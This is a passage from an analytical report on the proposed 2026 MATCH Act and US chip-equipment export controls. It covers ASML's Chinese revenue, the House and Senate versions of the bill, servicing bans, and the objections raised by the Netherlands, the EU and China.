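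### Can AI demand replace Chinese customers?

China accounted for 27 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025. Suppose a company with the same share has revenue of $30 billion, spends $4.5 billion on research and earns an operating profit of $9 billion. Losing all its Chinese sales would reduce its revenue by $8.1 billion and, if making the machines costs half their price, its profit by about $4 billion. It could keep its research budget and accept a profit of about $5 billion, or keep research at 15 percent of revenue and cut the budget by 27 percent, or $1.2 billion. Whether lost sales lead to less research, as the industry warns, therefore depends on what managers and shareholders decide.

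The company's other sales would have to grow by 37 percent to make up for the lost revenue. This would take about two and a half years at 13 percent a year, the rate at which the whole equipment market grew in 2025. AI demand can plausibly replace that much Chinese revenue, but the controls may still cost the company sales, depending on how much it can produce. If it has more orders than it can fill, it can sell a machine barred from China to another customer and lose little. If it has spare capacity, it could have supplied both customers, so it loses the Chinese sale even in a year of record revenue. The same controls would cost the company much more if AI investment slowed.

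Some suppliers could also win back Chinese customers more easily than others. ASML has no equal competitor in China, so plants there would probably return to it if the restrictions ended. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron sell etching and deposition tools, in which Chinese companies have advanced further, and a plant that has adapted its process to a Naura tool has less reason to switch back. AI orders mostly help these companies sell advanced tools, and do less to replace orders from Chinese plants that make older chips, which have been large buyers of equipment. However, Schumacher points out that toolmakers have kept leading customers such as TSMC. They can still learn from the most demanding plants even if they earn less in China.

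How much American companies lose also depends on who takes over their sales. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) simulates a complete break in semiconductor trade between the United States and China. It was published by ITIF, a think tank that wants semiconductor controls kept to a minimum. The simulated break goes far beyond the actual controls and covers chips, not the machines that make them. In the simulation, American companies lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. Mainland Chinese companies gain only $9 billion, while companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan together gain $62 billion.

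## The MATCH Act and the allies' objections, 2026

American companies cannot service chipmaking machines in advanced Chinese plants, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls this a major gap in the controls. In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to close it. The bill would set the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries a deadline for matching US restrictions on China. If they missed it, the Commerce Department would have to apply US rules to their companies' machines.

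### Which machines and plants the bill covers

Officials, mainly from the Commerce and State Departments, would first identify the equipment and the plants that need controls. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the House committee's version, defines "key chokepoint" equipment as any machine or component that no "country of concern", chiefly China, makes both in high volume and to the standard of the global market leader.

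The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) defines this test more precisely. Equipment is exempt from the controls only if producers in countries of concern can meet 75 percent of those countries' demand and advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be at least as willing to buy their tools as the market leader's. If Chinese plants wanted 100 immersion machines a year, Chinese companies would have to be able to make 75 of them, and a company like TSMC would have to find them as good as ASML's. Chinese companies meet only about half of China's demand for cleaning tools, so even these could count as a chokepoint under the Senate version. The House version does not define "high volume", which leaves officials more freedom.

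The bill covers some equipment regardless of the test's result. The Senate version names all immersion DUV machines and several kinds of etching and deposition tools. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that an amendment removed one of these, cryogenic etching tools, and left DUV lithography as the only ban covering all of China. But the House committee's text also includes two entire entries of the US control list and all equipment that the United States or an ally already controls under a presumption of denial.

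The plants include those in China that make advanced chips, and facilities belonging to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC or any Chinese toolmaker. The Senate version adds Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong, and companies that have joint ventures or research agreements with any of these firms. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), lawmakers want to cover whole companies because a chipmaker could buy equipment for an older plant and later move it to a more advanced one. Both versions exempt existing plants owned by companies based outside the countries of concern, such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC.

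Restricting Chinese toolmakers could matter as much as restricting chipmakers. China's new immersion machines contain critical Japanese components, which Japan would have to stop exporting under the bill. Banning only ASML's machines would give the Chinese manufacturer more customers, but banning the components as well would make it harder for the manufacturer to supply those customers.

### What allies would have to adopt

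Allies would have to control exports of the listed equipment to all of China. They would refuse almost all licence applications, and companies would need a licence to service machines already there. For the listed plants, allies would have to restrict every product that US law could cover, including ordinary ones such as vacuum pumps.

Most allies lack the legal power to single out China or named Chinese companies, so both versions also accept other policies with the "same practical effect". The Dutch government already requires a licence to export immersion machines to any country outside the EU. It could keep that rule and refuse every application to export to China. Doing the same for pumps would take much more work, because the government would have to add them to its control list and process licences for harmless sales to countries such as Brazil.

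Neither version defines "same practical effect", so American officials would decide whether an ally had achieved it. Under the House version, they would have to consider how an ally handles licence applications as well as its written rules. This requirement addresses the main weakness of the December 2024 exemptions, which did not ensure that allies applied their controls strictly.

It would also weaken an ally's incentive to introduce its own controls. Suppose again that an ally's companies sell $1 billion of equipment a year to the affected plants, that its own officials would approve 40 percent of these sales, and that American officials would refuse them all.

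| | Sales if Washington imposes its rule | Sales if the ally adopts its own controls |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption of December 2024 | 0 | $400 million |
| MATCH Act | 0 | Close to 0 |

Under the MATCH Act, an ally that imposed the ban itself would mainly keep formal authority over its own exports, but it would be responsible for the ban and might face Chinese retaliation. A government that waited for Washington to impose it could at least tell Beijing that it had objected.

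The bill addresses the fear of backfilling by setting the same deadline for all supplier countries, so the Netherlands would have less reason to worry that Nikon would take over ASML's sales. Both versions also direct officials to assess what incentives might persuade allies to cooperate, but neither provides money to compensate them.

### What happens if an ally refuses

The Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to equipment from any country that had not complied. It could claim jurisdiction over a machine under the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) or because the machine contained any US content. The House version counts only controlled American parts, but the Senate version leaves out the word "controlled", so if officials read it literally, an ordinary American screw would be enough to bring a machine under US jurisdiction.

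The department could also restrict the American components that go into foreign machines. The House version mentions deep-ultraviolet light sources as a possible chokepoint. Washington could let Cymer, ASML's American subsidiary, keep supplying them only if the finished machines did not go to China.

The two versions differ in how much discretion they leave the administration. Under the House version, officials would have to certify that all supplier countries had complied or give Congress a list of those that had not, and controls on the listed countries would follow. Under the Senate version, officials would judge each country separately. Before imposing controls, they would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially undermine US national security. An administration that did not want a confrontation could hesitate to certify this, although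 the bill would require it to reach a decision on every country.

Washington could lift its controls once an ally had adopted equivalent ones. If officials established that the ally had later weakened its controls, they would have to restore the US controls within 60 days of that finding.

### The two timetables

The table assumes, for illustration, that the bill becomes law on 1 January 2027.

| Step | House version | Senate version |
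|---|---|---|
| Officials identify equipment and plants | 1 April 2027 (90 days) | 2 March 2027 (60 days) |
| Officials inform Congress about talks with allies | 1 May 2027 (120 days) | 1 April 2027 (90 days) |
| Deadline for allies | 29 August 2027 (240 days) | 31 May 2027 (150 days) |
| Deadline after the one permitted extension | 28 October 2027 (300 days) | 29 August 2027 (240 days) |
| Law expires | 1 January 2032 | No expiry date |

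The House version would give allies almost three months longer than the Senate version. The Senate deadline, if fully extended, falls on the same day as the House deadline without an extension. Both versions allow an extension only if an ally is already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and US officials report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

Allies would have only part of this time to write their rules, because they would not know exactly which equipment and plants to cover until officials had identified them. The Senate version could leave them 90 days. The first Dutch controls on DUV machines took effect 329 days after the American rules of October 2022, a delay that would have missed even the latest House deadline. The Dutch government has since shown that it can add machines to its list overnight, but it would need legislation to gain the power to restrict named Chinese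 customers.

ChinaTalk expects the act to make US controls "almost immutable", because no president could reverse them without Congress. This applies more to the Senate version than to the House version, which expires after five years.

### How the bill entered the defence bill

The sponsors sought to attach the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its version in April by 36 votes to 8, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece opposing the Act.

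In June the MATCH Act's House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, proposed a revised text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require U.S. officials to consult allies when choosing which equipment and plants to control, and would let them keep their certifications to Congress confidential. An ally could then tighten its licensing without either government announcing it, much as CoCom's members once hid their restrictions.

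*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by the Office of Senator Banks, reported in July that the Senate's defence bill would include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A day later, the journalist Maggie Eastland reported, citing unnamed sources, that Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed, that they had made few changes, and that they could release the combined defence bill within days. Both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it.

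It is uncertain which timetable the negotiators chose, because they have not yet published the text. The Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* says allies would have eight months, which matches the House version's 240 days. But the Senate version also allows 240 days with its extension, so the eight months could come from either version.

Eastland's sources did describe one change, from an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in an earlier text to a requirement that companies get US permission first. This resembles the House version, which requires a licence for servicing, while the Senate version requires officials to deny the licence.

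The change may make less difference than it seems. The House version also requires officials to certify each year that they and the allies review servicing applications under "the same standard" as export applications, which appears to mean a presumption of denial. If the final text keeps this clause, companies could apply for permission but would rarely get it.

### Why servicing matters

Chinese chipmakers have already bought many of the machines the bill would stop them from buying. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts their purchases of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 at more than $13 billion. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough to expand for three years. The same article says that without ASML's maintenance, yields in Chinese plants would start to fall within 12 to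 18 months, but gives no source for this estimate.

Suppose a chipmaker has 20 immersion machines in use and six in storage. If it installs two a year, a ban on new sales would not affect it for three years. If it also loses servicing and its yield falls from 40 to 30 percent after eighteen months, it would make a quarter fewer working chips. It would need almost seven extra machines to make up for this, more than it has in storage.

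Under a servicing ban, Chinese engineers would try to maintain the machines themselves, and the toolmaker Naura has already developed replacement parts for American etching equipment. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran, told the Hindustan Times that Aishengna, the company building China's immersion machines, would probably take over responsibility for ASML's machines. Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. The ban could therefore reduce Chinese chip production for a few years while helping a future competitor learn how ASML's machines behave in daily use.

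A licence requirement might limit this risk if officials used it selectively. They could let ASML maintain machines in plants that make simple chips but not on SMIC's most advanced lines. ASML would keep some engineers in China, and fewer customers would need Aishengna's help. But officials would have to know what each plant was making, and a presumption of denial would leave them little discretion.

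### What ASML could lose

Press figures for China's share of ASML's sales differ, partly because some leave out servicing.

| Period | China's share | What the figure probably covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 33% | Machine sales, although IO+ describes it as revenue |
| 2025 | 29.1% | Total net sales |
| January–September 2026 | 19% | Total revenue |
| 2026, ASML's forecast | About 20% | Total net sales |

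The 29.1 percent figure and the forecast come from Zhang (2026), *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. CSIS put the 2025 share at 27 percent. ASML's total revenue that year was €32.7 billion, so 29.1 percent is about €9.5 billion.

Estimates of what a servicing ban would cost vary even more. IO+ reports that people usually cite $1 billion to $1.5 billion of service revenue, but that ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, warned that a full ban could reduce revenue by 14–15 percent and operating income by 16–17 percent. Based on 2025 revenue, the lost revenue would be €4.6–4.9 billion.

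Dassen's estimate equals almost three-quarters of the business ASML expects in China in 2026, so it must include more than servicing. He may assume that Chinese customers would stop buying machines that ASML could not maintain. The loss would be large, but China's share has fallen since 2025, so ASML already depends less on these customers.

### Would the bill protect the allies' lead?

The bill's supporters think the allies will lose the Chinese market anyway. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out. China's domestic-equipment requirement supports his argument. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, endorses the bill as a way to close the "allied gap" in export controls. IO+ quotes the group calling DUV lithography the most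 controllable chokepoint in China's AI supply chain, a claim supported by SMIC's reliance on ASML's machines for AI processors.

Dassen argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. The Hindustan Times shares the industry's concern about research budgets and adds that Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron depend on China even more than ASML does.

Which side is right depends largely on how long China needs to develop a good immersion machine. If Aishengna needs ten more years to catch up with ASML, the ban could deny China a lot of production. If it needs only three or four, the ban would mainly give it customers sooner. The bill's restrictions on components make the longer estimate more likely, if Japan enforces them.

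The bill would also affect far more than AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which carmakers and electronics companies use in large numbers, and it could not expand this production without new DUV machines. The Hindustan Times expects tighter supplies of these chips and of older memory chips, while memory prices are already rising. According to Amuse on X, the White House asked congressional staff to limit the bill to equipment for advanced chips. That would be hard, because multi-patterning lets chipmakers make advanced chips on the same immersion machines they use for simple ones.

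Moolenaar's committee also found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers increased their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. Supporters cite this increase as a reason for stricter controls. Because the figures include sales by American companies, they do not show how much of the increase was backfilling by the allies.

### Does a fixed deadline help negotiations?

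Amuse on X argues that Congress would weaken the president's position by deciding in advance what allies must offer. It imagines the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, agreeing to end servicing of the most capable machines at several advanced Chinese plants, share intelligence and let Washington check compliance. In return, the Netherlands could keep licensing sales to older plants case by case. The president might prefer this to a wider ban that takes longer to work, but the MATCH Act would let him accept it only if it had the same practical effect as US controls.

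Supporters can reply that allies have less reason to offer anything if they doubt that Washington will act. Allies had grounds for such doubt in 2025, when the administration suspended the Affiliates Rule after six weeks in return for Chinese concessions. A law that the president could not trade away would make the threat more believable. Because the bill also requires controls on American equipment, it could reassure allies that Washington would not ask them to give up sales and then relax its own restrictions in a deal with Beijing.

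According to Amuse on X, the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Foreign Trade Council and the chip-equipment association SEMI asked Senate leaders in October to reconsider the export-control amendments. They warned that technical definitions written into law would become outdated and that rigid rules would damage cooperation with allies. Annual reviews in both versions would let officials add equipment, but officials could not easily remove items Congress had named.

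### The Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government has opposed the bill since the spring. In June, the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to discuss it and came away irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). By November, the foreign ministry was calling the bill's claim to jurisdiction over Dutch exports "unacceptable". The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that his government was focused on preventing the bill from passing.

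The next day, Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might become unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Members of parliament then wrote directly to Congress, arguing that Washington risked undermining the technological lead it wanted to protect (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*).

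The main Dutch objection is about who decides which exports to allow. Omroep Brabant's *Wat is de Match Act en waarom maakt ASML zich zorgen*, an explainer from a regional broadcaster, notes that the US law would not formally overrule Dutch law. ASML could have a valid Dutch licence and still be unable to ship a machine without breaking American rules. The Dutch government accepts export controls in principle and has extended its own several times, but it wants to assess each sale itself and to agree on restrictions voluntarily.

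The Netherlands opposes the bill but might still comply with it. According to Amuse on X, Jetten planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, and Sjoerdsma said that if it passed, the Netherlands would ask the administration not to enforce it. The Senate version would give Trump slightly more room to agree than the House version.

Amuse on X reports that the European Union also objected to the bill, which makes the Netherlands less likely to face Washington or Beijing alone. Japan would have to meet the same deadlines, for components as well as finished tools.

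### China's response

Beijing denounced the bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). IO+ reports that China could respond by further limiting exports of critical raw materials to the United States and Europe.

China could also punish companies directly. Decrees it adopted in 2026 threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If Washington refused ASML a licence for maintenance it had already promised a Chinese customer for five years, ASML would break Chinese law by complying with the American ban. The conflict would remain under a Dutch ban if China treated that as a foreign sanction too.

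### American chip sales to China

Critics in Europe also complain that the United States asks its allies to give up sales while American companies earn money in China. The administration allowed Nvidia to sell advanced AI chips there in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. IO+ reports that Dutch and German politicians, including European Parliament members Bart Groothuis and Bernd Lange, think such selective enforcement could erode European trust in American leadership on technology controls.

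Stricter rules for ASML than for Nvidia are hard to justify if the aim is to limit China's AI capabilities over the next few years, because a chip gives its buyer computing power immediately, while a machine first has to make chips. American officials could answer that selling a machine is more dangerous because it can make chips for decades, but that argument depends on a longer-term aim.

The complaint has weakened somewhat since the autumn. Nvidia said in its latest earnings call that it had stopped selling H200 chips, the most advanced it was licensed to export to China. It told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although according to Eastland it had earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. In November the Commerce Department also issued a rule that begins to restrict Chinese companies' access to large groups of AI chips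 in other countries.

Another measure in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell processors for at least 18 months. As Eastland describes the bill, it would not stop the administration from again licensing sales of the H200, which is one generation older, even while the MATCH Act kept ASML from selling China the machines to make such chips itself.
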